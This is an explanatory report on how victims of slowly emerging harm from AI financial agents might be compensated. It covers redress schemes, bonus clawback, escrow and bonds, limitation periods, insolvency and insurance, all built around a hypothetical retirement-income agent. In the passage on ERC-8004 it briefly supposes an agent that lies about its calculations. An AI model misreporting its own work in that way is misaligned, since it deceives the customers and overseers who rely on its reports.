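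Some harms have no sensible price. A person whom an agent wrongly screened out of a job can get a flat sum as an acknowledgement, but they might value a fresh, fair application more. Someone who has come to depend on an agent and can no longer manage their own finances probably needs a person's help more than a payment.

Timing also matters for people who don't know they were harmed. The retirement-income company has their records and already pays them every month, so it can put the money into their savings first and explain afterwards. It should still write to each person, since an unexpected payment can look like a scam and a lump sum can affect means-tested benefits. In *TR14/14* (2014), the FCA undertook to make sure that PPI firms took fair steps towards customers at high risk of a mis-sale who had not complained. A deployer with a good log could go further and compensate people without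 requiring a complaint.

Automatic payment may be the only design that works when losses are spread thinly across many customers. The motor finance scheme is expected to cost about £176 to run for each agreement that lenders are likely to compensate. That is tolerable when the average payment is £829, but far too much when an agent has cost each customer £15 a year. A program that credits two million accounts overnight could return even such small sums. Former customers are harder to reach, and the company should hold their money for them instead of keeping it.

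### Claims firms and mass complaints

If victims have to come forward, claims firms and some law firms will offer to pursue compensation for them in return for a share of it. The FCA warns that this share may exceed 30 per cent in motor finance. On the average payment of £829, 30 per cent is about £250. The National Audit Office estimated that claims firms received between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the PPI compensation paid from 2011 to 2015.

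Claims firms did reach some people who would never have complained. But the FCA ran a publicity campaign in the two years before the 2019 complaints deadline, and over that period the claims firms' share of complaints fell from 55 to 45 per cent, making individuals the main source. The campaign cost £42.2 million, paid by 18 firms, which was far less than the billions claims firms took in fees.

Claims firms also sent large numbers of speculative enquiries. In the last 14 months of the campaign, PPI firms received 46.7 million requests to check whether somebody had ever had a policy, and 92 per cent of these came through claims firms, mostly in bulk spreadsheets. Only about 19 per cent of the people whose records PPI firms searched had ever had one. Separately, 26 per cent of decisions on complaints were that there was no policy.

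AI could make this much worse by reducing the cost of writing a complaint. Suppose a claims firm earns £250 from each successful case. If a complaint costs £20 to prepare, about one in 12 has to succeed for the firm to break even. If an AI model writes it for 10p, one in 2,500 is enough.

Fees can restore some restraint. Since April 2025, the ombudsman has charged claims firms and other professional representatives £250 for each case beyond a small free allowance, reduced to £75 if the customer wins. At those rates, the same claims firm would need to win about 59 per cent of its ombudsman cases to break even. But the fees apply only to cases that reach the ombudsman, and the company accused of mis-selling has to answer every complaint first.

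Customers can also use AI to write their own complaints, without giving up 30 per cent of the money. This could greatly help people who struggle with official letters, so banning AI-written complaints would hurt some of the people whom redress most often misses. It would be better to make the wording of a complaint matter less. If the deployer has already searched its log and calculated what it owes each customer, it learns nothing new from a thousand more letters about the same faulty forecast, and it can match each one to a payment already on its way.

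## Clawbacks and withheld payments

By the time the pension company compensates its retirement-income customers, the managers who approved the agent may have spent the bonuses they earned from its early sales. The company pays that compensation, and the managers' bonuses aren't reduced. An employer can put bonuses at risk by deferring them, which means holding back part of the pay for several years. Reducing deferred pay before the employee receives it is called malus, and recovering pay the employee has already received is called clawback. These definitions follow guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness.

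Malus is easier than clawback because the employer still holds the money. An employee who has been paid may have spent the money or may go to court to keep it.

The main purpose of clawbacks and withheld payments is to influence the original decision. A manager who could lose a bonus if the agent's plans turn out badly has a reason to test the agent's forecasts before launch. The money recovered would do little for customers, since it normally goes back to the employer and would rarely come close to the £124 million needed to restore the victims' savings.

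### When the threat is large enough

Let *G* be what a manager gains now from a bad decision, *R* the sum she would lose if it came to light, *q* the chance of losing it, *T* the delay in years and *r* the rate at which she discounts the future. The threat deters her only if

*G < qR / (1 + r)ᵀ*.

Suppose a manager will earn a £50,000 bonus if she launches the agent without testing its forecast. She discounts the future at 8 per cent a year. Her employer can recover pay for seven years, and if the fault appears within that time, there is a 60 per cent chance that the employer will recover hers.

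| Fault appears after | Pay at risk | Expected loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £50,000 | £23,800 |
| 3 years | £150,000 | £71,400 |
| 6 years | £150,000 | £56,700 |
| 8 years | £150,000 | £0 |

Putting only the £50,000 bonus at risk can't deter her, because recovery is uncertain and late. The employer must also be able to take other pay. If the fault appears after eight years, she loses nothing, no matter how many customers run out of money.

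### British bank pay

British bank pay rules apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose work significantly affects a bank's risks. Until October 2025, higher-paid senior managers had to wait seven years for the last of their deferred bonus and received none of it for the first three. The PRA and FCA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered and let senior managers' payments start earlier. Banks must defer at least 40 per cent of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60 per cent of anything above that.

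The table shows how much of a senior manager's £400,000 bonus a bank could still withhold if it deferred 40 per cent and paid the deferred part in equal yearly instalments as early as the rules allowed.

| Harm discovered after | Still withheld, old rules | Still withheld, new rules | Clawback available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £160,000 | £80,000 | Yes |
| 4 years | £96,000 | £0 | Yes |
| 6 years | £32,000 | £0 | Yes |
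| 8 years | £0 | £0 | Only if the bank extended the period |

Under the PRA Rulebook, a bank can normally claw back an award for seven years after making it. For a senior manager, the bank can extend this to ten years if an investigation has begun and the bank notifies the manager within the first seven. The PRA originally proposed a clawback period of six years from the date the employee became entitled to the money, so an instalment deferred for four years would have been recoverable until year ten.

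Suppose a bank ran the retirement-income agent and awarded bonuses for its launch in 2028. It would have paid the last deferred instalment by 2032. The first sign of harm would appear in 2035, just as the clawback period was ending, and the investigation would take two more years. The bank could claw back a senior manager's bonus only if it opened the investigation and gave notice almost immediately, and less senior staff would keep their full bonuses.

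The PRA and FCA defended the shorter deferral period with an analysis in which 70 per cent of adverse outcomes came to light within four years and fewer than half within three. *CP16/24* (2024), their consultation before the reform, calls these findings "indicative rather than definitive". The analysis drew on large firms' reports from 2018 to 2022, so it could count only harm already discovered. The consultation also acknowledges that some harms take much longer to emerge, citing at least a decade for PPI.

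Long deferral also has drawbacks. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, studied pay at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019 and found some evidence that deferring bonuses for longer increased bankers' total pay, which suggests that banks compensated staff for the wait and the risk. The regulators add that longer deferral seems to have shifted pay towards fixed salaries, which a bank can't reduce later. These effects are a reasonable argument against a seven-year deferral for every senior banker. The argument is weaker for managers who launch pension products, and banks remain free to set longer periods for them.

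In 80 per cent of the risk events that led banks to reduce some employees' deferred pay, they didn't reduce any senior manager's pay. Banks must now consider reducing the pay of managers who could reasonably be held responsible. The rules don't cover insurers, and small banks are exempt from the clawback requirements.

### Restatements and lapsed policies

American listed companies must have a written clawback policy under Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022. If a company has to correct its past accounts, it must recover any bonus that executives received because the original figures were wrong. The policy covers the three completed financial years before the correction became necessary, according to Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022). It applies whether the cause was a mistake or misconduct.

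This would miss most mis-selling. A company that sells an unsuitable policy does receive the premium, so its accounts can be correct. If it has to compensate customers years later, it generally records a new cost and leaves the old profits unchanged. Even if the accounts did need correcting, a three-year period would be too short for the retirement-income agent.

Companies can adopt broader clawback policies. McDonald's recovered $105 million from a former chief executive over allegations that he had covered up inappropriate relationships with employees, according to Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements*. A company's policy could likewise allow it to recover pay over unsuitable advice.

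Insurers have long used a different kind of clawback for commission. An insurer may pay a broker several years' commission when a customer buys a policy, then take part of it back if the customer cancels early. A broker who is paid £960 upfront for 48 months' commission repays £720 if the customer cancels after 12 months. This discourages brokers from selling policies that customers soon cancel, but it also gives them a reason to talk customers out of cancelling policies they don't need. A broker whose customers all kept useless policies for 20 years, as Michele Barker kept her PPI, would have repaid nothing.

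### How often companies recover pay

American companies rarely used clawbacks before the new rule. Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020), in *Where are the Clawbacks?*, found that firms almost never recovered executives' pay despite thousands of accounting corrections between 2004 and 2019. Firms were more likely to recover pay when the correction was severe or involved alleged misconduct.

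The SEC's new clawback rule has led to few recoveries so far. About 250 companies reported a relevant correction in 2024, but only two sought money back, according to *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025), which summarises research by Olga Usvyatsky. In roughly half of a sample of about 30 explanations, companies said the correction hadn't affected the figures used to set bonuses. Macy's recovered $600,000 in 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery costs, according to the University of Colorado's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025).

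A low number of recoveries doesn't prove that the threat failed, since a perfect deterrent would never be used. Research announced by the University at Buffalo (2025) found that companies responded to the rule by hiring more accountants and paying higher audit fees, and that they did not inflate executives' pay to compensate. This is encouraging, but it concerns the quality of accounts rather than advice. The companies spent money to avoid the event that triggers a clawback, so a rule triggered by bad advice might lead them to spend more on checking advice. It might also make managers more reluctant to admit that the advice was bad.

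### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo took back an unusually large amount of pay over improper sales. Its branch staff, under pressure to meet sales goals, sold customers products they didn't need and opened some accounts without their permission. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), written by its independent directors, allegations of improper sales rose from 2007 to a peak in late 2013. Until 2014, nobody told the board that sales practices were a noteworthy risk. The directors began taking pay from the most senior executives in September 2016, after the bank settled with the authorities.

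The bank put the total at more than $180 million. Wells Fargo (2017) gives the breakdown for the chief executive and the head of the retail bank.

| What the bank took | John Stumpf | Carrie Tolstedt |
|---|---|---|
| Share awards not yet due | $41m | $19m |
| Share options not yet used | – | $47m |
| Earlier share awards, already paid | $28m | – |

The bank had already paid out only about a fifth of this $135 million. That was the $28 million it paid Stumpf in March 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The case is therefore better evidence for withholding pay than for recovering it.

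The bank also had an early warning. The share of new accounts into which customers put a meaningful deposit fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. If deferred bonuses had depended on that share, the bank could have cut them years earlier, although staff might have started depositing small sums in the accounts themselves.

Fines on individuals became harder to secure over time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined Stumpf $17.5 million and Tolstedt $17 million, according to Banking Dive. In January 2025 it also fined the former audit director Paul McLinko $1.5 million, but that April he settled for $50,000. It ordered Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's former risk officer, to pay $10 million, then settled with her in November without a fine. Banking Dive links these settlements to a wider policy change under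 the Trump administration. Delay was therefore not the only cause, but a penalty that takes nine years to settle is exposed to such changes.

### An agent with no pay to lose

An AI agent has no pay for a deployer to claw back, and the version that wrote the £14,000 plans may be long retired. The company could train a newer version on the results of those plans, which might improve its future advice, although the correction would come seven years late. The prospect of that training would not have deterred the old version from giving bad advice, because it had no stake in what would happen to a successor.

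Deterrence therefore has to work through people and companies.

The deployer's executives decide how much to test the agent, what to reward it for and when to launch it. Clawing back or withholding their pay makes sense if they ignored a warning or skipped a test, but less sense if no reasonable test would have found the flaw. A lookback review could distinguish these cases if the reviewers judged the launch decision without knowing how customers fared.

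The deployer's fees are a larger sum. Suppose the pension company charges each retirement-income customer £300 a year and has to set aside a fifth. If 20,000 people join each year, customers will have paid for about 490,000 years of service in total after seven years. The fund would then hold about £29 million before interest, less than a quarter of the £124 million in redress. Covering all of the redress would require setting aside about £253 of every £300. Withheld fees could give the company a strong reason to be careful, but they couldn't on their own cover the redress for a serious failure.

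Clawing back the model provider's fees would probably have little effect. If the provider earned £2 per customer a year, it would have received less than £1 million over the same period, a small sum for a large technology company. Taking the fees back might also be unfair, since the pension company chose the optimistic forecast. Penalising the provider makes more sense when the fault is in the model itself, particularly if the provider knew about the fault and didn't disclose it.

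### Staged fees, escrow and bonds

A customer or regulator could insist that the deployer earn its fees in stages, as results arrive. Some AI companies already charge by result, but those results come quickly. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents each time its customer-service agent, Fin, resolved a query. A query could count as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. A customer who received a confident but wrong answer about a pension might leave that way, and Intercom could still charge for it.

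The result that a payment depends on matters more than how long the payment is delayed. Contingent fees for pension transfer advice, which the FCA has largely banned, were paid only if the transfer went ahead. Paying a retirement-income company according to its customers' remaining savings would reward it for a rising market and for discouraging customers from spending. Releasing the withheld money according to the quality of the plans would be better. An independent reviewer could read 300 plans from each year's intake after three, six and ten years, using anything learned since about the agent's faults, but without seeing how each customer had fared.

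An independent custodian should hold the money in escrow until the agreed conditions are met, so the deployer can't spend it. For the retirement-income agent, the custodian would have to hold each year's fees for at least nine years, to allow seven for the harm to appear and two for the investigation.

Having to hold a fifth of its fees in escrow for ten years would be very hard on a small firm. A firm with £1 million a year in fees and £100,000 in profit would be £100,000 short of cash each year at first, and the fund would eventually reach £2 million. If the firm borrowed that sum at 9 per cent while the escrow account earned 4 per cent, the difference would cost it £100,000 a year, its entire profit.

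A performance bond ties up less cash. For a yearly fee, a bank or insurer promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the firm fails to meet its obligations. If the fee were 2 per cent, for example, a £2 million bond would cost £40,000 a year. The issuer can usually reclaim what it pays from the firm, so the firm still has a reason to be careful. But an issuer with no record of an agent's long-term results might charge far more or demand cash as security, which would tie up the firm's money again.

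Bonds can work for damage that lasts. Since 1977, US federal law has required coal mining companies to post a bond before they dig, and regulators release it in stages as the companies restore the land. Some states accepted large companies' own promises to pay instead of outside security, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI deployer's promise to pay from future profits would have the same weakness.

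Some proposals would also require a deposit on AI agents' work. ERC-8004, a draft standard published in 2025 for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, allows for checkers who put up money and rerun an agent's work. Rerunning the work could expose an agent that lied about its calculations, but it wouldn't have caught the £14,000 plan, because the same optimistic forecast would usually produce the same plan.

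Deployers would probably raise prices to cover any of these arrangements, much as banks seem to have paid staff more to accept deferral. The arrangements can still reward care, because if every company charges £20 more but only those with sound plans get their withheld fees back, careful companies earn more than careless ones. But customers pay for this protection, and some people will go without advice if it costs too much.

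Companies might also leave the market. A model provider earning £2 per customer would be unlikely to guarantee even a tenth of the £124 million, and could forbid deployers from using its model for retirement planning. Small deployers might leave too, which would put more customers in the hands of a few large companies and make a shared fault more damaging. A regulator could limit this by requiring escrow or a bond only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and by reducing the amount for firms whose older plans had passed independent review.

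## Time limits, insolvency and insurance: who is left to pay

Few deployers are likely to have escrow or a bond behind their agents, so most victims of slow harm will need to find someone who is still liable and can still pay. In British retail finance, the first candidate is the deployer. According to Albu, the FCA's November 2026 statement on agents keeps the regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance, even if the firm bought the AI system from another company. The firm must also show that it understands how autonomous the system is and what risks it creates.

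The regulator can fine or ban senior managers who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The fines do not go to customers, who have to claim against the firm. It is unclear which steps are reasonable when an agent makes the decisions. Mills (2026) notes in *The Mills Review* that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers. However, no firm argued for changing the rules on senior managers. Rundle thinks AI exposes a gap in those managers' accountability.

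A customer can sue the firm for breach of contract, negligence or breaking the FCA's detailed rules, but not for breaching the Consumer Duty alone. If an agent followed every detailed rule and still served a customer badly, the customer would probably have to rely on the ombudsman.

HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) sets out government plans to change how the ombudsman decides such cases. An ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly if it met the relevant FCA rules in force at the time. The government would also give itself the power to exclude some rules from this test or treat them differently, and is considering this for the FCA's broad Principles and the Consumer Duty. If it excluded the Duty, a company could argue, as the banks did over PPI, that following the detailed rules was enough.

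The firm can try to recover some of its costs from the model provider, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. For the retirement-income agent's 140,000 customers, a year's fees at £2 each come to £280,000, while the redress bill is £124 million.

### Advice from a general-purpose chatbot

Around 26 per cent of UK adults, or about 14 million people, trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though they may not all act on it. Mills found limited awareness that formal routes to recourse will not apply. The ombudsman and the FSCS, the compensation scheme for failed firms, mainly cover customers of regulated firms, which chatbot providers usually are not.

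Suppose the woman with £200,000 had no retirement-income agent and instead asked a chatbot how much she could safely withdraw, then told her pension company to pay her £14,000 a year. The pension company might owe her a warning, but it did not choose the figure. She could sue the chatbot's provider for negligence, but English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by careless advice unless the defendant took on responsibility for the advice, and the provider would point to its disclaimer. The FCA wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial advice. These would protect users who heed them, but would also make it harder for other users to claim.

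A company can't escape regulation just by calling itself a technology provider. According to Albu, the FCA lists financial advice, credit broking and payment services among the activities that may require authorisation. Albu also reports that the FCA says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. But the ombudsman normally can't take a complaint about a company that lacked the authorisation it needed. The FCA planned to review the boundary of regulation within three to six months of the Mills Review, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

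### Deadlines that pass before the harm appears

In England and Wales, a customer normally has six years to sue. In contract, the six years start when the firm breaks the contract, even if nobody has noticed. In negligence, they start when the customer suffers damage, but this often doesn't give victims of slow harm more time. In *Shore v Sedgwick* (2008), a man who had exchanged his company pension for a riskier income plan sued more than six years later. The Court of Appeal held that he had suffered damage as soon as he made the exchange, so he was too late.

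A client who takes on unwanted risk may be treated as suffering damage immediately when the deadline for a claim is worked out, but as having no loss when compensation is calculated. The British Steel redress scheme, for example, treated people as having no loss if their funds had grown enough.

Two exceptions help people who find out late. In negligence, a claimant can sue within three years of the date when they knew, or should have known, enough to bring a claim, but a long-stop ends all such claims 15 years after the negligent act, whatever the claimant knew. If the defendant deliberately concealed something important, the six years begin only when the claimant discovered it or could reasonably have done so, and the long-stop doesn't apply.

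In *Canada Square v Potter* (2023), a customer bought payment protection insurance in 2006 without knowing that more than 95 per cent of the premium was commission. She sued in 2018, and the Supreme Court held that her claim was in time because the lender had deliberately concealed the commission from her. But the court held that recklessness does not count as deliberate concealment.

A company that doesn't know its AI agent uses a faulty forecast isn't concealing the fault, but it probably is if it later finds out and keeps quiet. English courts have yet to settle whether a company deliberately conceals a fact when its agent withholds it from a customer without any manager knowing.

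#### The ombudsman's proposed ten-year limit

The ombudsman's present rules are more generous. A customer can complain within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when they knew or should have known they had cause to complain. There is no long-stop, but the Financial Services and Markets Bill would add one, ten years after the act or omission. Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* explains that the time limits for going to court would stay the same. The Bill has passed the House of Lords and was at around committee stage in the Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation* points out that even if the Bill becomes law soon, most of it will take effect only on dates the Treasury chooses.

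The table applies these limits to the woman whose agent set her plan in March 2028. It assumes she had no reason to suspect anything before the year shown.

| Route | Time limit | If she finds out in 2035 | If she finds out in 2047, when the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, contract | 6 years from the breach | Too late | Too late |
| Court, negligence | 6 years from damage or 3 from knowledge, with a 15-year long-stop | In time until 2038 | Too late |
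| Court, deliberate concealment | 6 years from discovery | In time | In time |
| Ombudsman, present rules | 6 years from the event or 3 from awareness | In time | In time |
| Ombudsman, under the Bill | The same, with a 10-year long-stop | In time until 2038 | Too late, unless the FCA makes an exception |

The assumption about suspicion is generous. A company would argue that she should have noticed her shrinking savings years before they ran out.

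She may have another argument if the agent keeps managing the money. Each month that it pays out too much without reconsidering the plan could be a new breach or omission, with its own deadline. A complaint in 2042 might then still cover the payments made since 2032, though not the original plan.

HM Treasury argues that very old complaints are hard for a quick and simple service to handle, and some respondents to its consultation cited missing records. Consumer representatives mostly wanted a longer limit or none, while some firms thought ten years was too long. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, Lord Sikka called the limit "a regressive step" and asked how people could learn of events that governments and regulators try to bury.

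Lost records are a weaker reason for a time limit when an AI agent made the decision, because the deployer can keep a complete log cheaply. A ten-year limit on complaints would remove one of the deployer's reasons to keep that log. The limit is easier to justify in disputes that depend on what somebody said at a meeting long ago.

How much damage the limit does will depend on its exceptions. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026) confirms that the limit would have exceptions in FCA rules, and MFMac (2026) expects pensions and other longer-term products to get a separate limit. A separate limit should protect someone who transferred a pension at 45 and retires at 65, provided it is longer than 20 years. It might not help a family whose budgeting agent never mentioned a state benefit, since a budgeting service is not a long-term product. HM Treasury describes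 the exceptions as focused on features that delay the discovery of a problem, so the FCA could base them on how long a harm stays hidden and include all kinds of agents.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, without the victim having to prove carelessness. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market or is substantially modified, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to emerge.

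If an agent sets a patient's dose slightly too high and slowly damages their kidneys, the patient could have until 25 years after the product's launch to sue, which is much better than anything available to a pension customer. The patient would need to know which version of the agent set the dose, because a substantial update starts a new ten-year period and a minor one doesn't.

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the woman with the £14,000 plan could not use it even if she lived in France. Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also excludes purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made some claims under national law easier to prove, but withdrew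 it in 2025.

### Firms that fail before the claims arrive

A customer with a valid claim against a failed company is usually one of many unsecured creditors, who share what is left after secured lenders are paid. British advice firms have often had little to share. The rules have allowed a small firm to operate with as little as £20,000 of capital. The average loss per claim in the early British Steel cases that the FSCS resolved was £82,600, more than four times that amount.

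If the pension company failed, the FSCS, which paid most of the steelworkers' compensation, could also compensate most of the retirement-income agent's customers in full. Their average loss is about £11,000, far below the FSCS's £85,000 limit for investment claims.

However, the £124 million would come from a levy on other firms. Careful companies would therefore help pay for harm caused by a careless company's agent, and would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. If several companies had used the same faulty model, those left to pay the levy might also face similar claims.

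Regulators have tried to keep the money inside the firm that caused the harm. In April 2022 the FCA made emergency rules to stop firms that had advised British Steel members from disposing of assets to avoid paying redress. In *Capital deduction for redress* (2023), it proposed that advice firms set capital aside once they identified a likely redress bill, and that firms without enough capital be restricted from paying money out. The FCA found that 75 firms had caused 95 per cent of the £760 million the FSCS paid out for failed advice firms between 2016 and 2022.

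Such rules help when a firm knows or ought to know that it has a problem, but they do little when nobody has found the fault. The pension company could lawfully pay dividends for seven years while its liability to customers grew by about £18 million a year on average. By the time it found that it probably owed compensation, it might already have paid the money to its shareholders.

### What happened at Character.AI

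Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, shows how quickly a young AI company can lose its value. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3 per cent of its earlier valuation. The sale still needs court approval.

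A buyer in a US bankruptcy sale can take a company's assets free of most of its old debts. People with claims against the company then have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and whatever else it still owns. The court also sets a deadline for submitting claims. The families suing Character.AI knew what they had lost, but someone whose harm emerges slowly might learn of it years after that deadline.

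Bankrupt asbestos companies have set up trusts to pay people who would fall ill later. This was possible partly because the courts knew which diseases to expect and roughly how many people would develop them. A bankruptcy court could hardly set money aside for an undiscovered fault in an AI agent.

The users' records were also for sale, and 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Excluding children's data protects their privacy, but someone still has to preserve any of it needed for the lawsuits.

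A deployer's decision log could end up in the same position. The buyer might want the customers' data for training or marketing but have no interest in keeping evidence of the old owner's mistakes. A regulator could require deployers to name in advance a custodian who would take over the log if the company failed and release it only for claims and reviews.

### Insurance in force in the wrong year

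British advice firms must carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims arising from bad work. Insurers normally sell it on a claims-made basis, so a policy covers claims that customers make during its year, even if the work was done earlier. The alternative is a policy that covers acts done during its year, however late the claims arrive. The difference hardly matters when harm appears quickly, but a claims-made policy can leave slow harm uninsured because the claim may come after the policy has ended.

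| What happens after the agent sets the plan in 2028 | Cover for claims made in 2035 | Cover for acts done in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps trading and renews on the same terms | Pays | Pays |
| The insurer excludes AI from 2031 | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| The company closes in 2032 | Doesn't pay, unless it bought cover for after it closed | Pays |
| The 2028 insurer has failed | Pays | Pays little or nothing, unless a guarantee fund steps in |

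Cover for acts done in a given year looks much better for victims, but insurers have reason to dislike it. Asbestos claims reached them decades after they had sold the policies and spent the premiums. The cover also loses value with inflation. At 3 per cent a year, a £10 million limit agreed in 2028 would be worth about £5.5 million in 2028 money after twenty years.

If a company tells its insurer about circumstances that could lead to claims, its current claims-made policy will usually cover those claims even if they arrive after the policy ends. This partly solves the problem and gives a company that spots a fault in 2034 a good reason to report it at once. If it stays silent until renewal, the insurer may refuse to pay because the company hid what it knew.

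When an insured firm becomes insolvent, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets its victims claim directly from the insurer. But they get only the cover the firm bought, with its exclusions and limits.

Insurance can also fail because each person's loss is too small. In *Lloyds TSB General Insurance v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003), TSB companies had paid about £125 million to some 22,000 customers who had received bad pension advice. Under their policy, the companies had to bear the first £1 million of each claim, and no customer's claim exceeded £35,000. They argued that all the claims counted as one because they came from a single failure to train and monitor their advisers. The House of Lords disagreed, and the insurers did not have to pay.

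A deployer might do better with a similar clause, because a single faulty forecast is more like one act than the conduct of hundreds of advisers is. But treating the claims as one means a single limit applies to all of them. A £5 million policy would then cover 4 per cent of the pension company's £124 million.

#### AI exclusions and AI policies

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. These apply to general liability insurance, which mostly covers injury and property damage, so an exclusion like Berkley's would matter far more to a firm giving financial advice.

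Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy for AI failures with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It pays when a system performs worse than it did at first, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. That would be useful after a bad update, but it would not help the pension company, whose agent set 8 per cent of withdrawals too high from its first day and never got worse.

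The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. An insurer that must pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent properly before selling cover. This incentive weakens if the policy lasts one year and the harm takes seven years to appear, because the insurer can collect the premiums and stop renewing before the claims arrive.

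### Multiplying the chances

The retirement-income agent served 11,200 people badly. The table uses invented probabilities, assumed to be independent, to show how many of them would be compensated.

| What has to happen | Chance | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 0.7 | 7,840 |
| The claim is in time | 0.8 | 6,272 |
| The evidence proves it | 0.6 | 3,763 |
| Somebody liable can pay | 0.7 | 2,634 |
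| The payment reaches the victim | 0.5 | 1,317 |

About 12 per cent of the victims would get their money, roughly £15 million of the £124 million, even though each step has at least an even chance of success.

In practice the chances depend on one another, mainly because delay affects several at once. If the company discovers the fault after two years, the claims are in time, the log still exists and the company is probably still trading. After twelve years, the claims may be too late, the log may have been deleted and the company may have closed. Suppose early and late discovery are equally likely, and the three middle chances are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 after early discovery but 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 after late discovery. Each chance still has the same average as in the table, but about 3,200 people are paid if discovery is early and about 350 if it is late, an average of nearly 1,800.

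The victims' claims also all depend on the same company, the same log and probably the same insurer. If the log is lost, thousands of people lose their proof at once, so the overall outcome for victims is more likely to be very good or very bad than the average suggests.

Raising some of these chances can also lower others, because the more victims a review finds, the more the company has to pay. If automatic payments raised the last of these chances from 0.5 to 1, the bill would double. If that cut the chance that the company could pay from 0.7 to 0.4, only about 1,500 people would get their money. If the FSCS or enough insurance backed the company, the chance of payment could stay at 0.7, and about 2,600 people would get their money.
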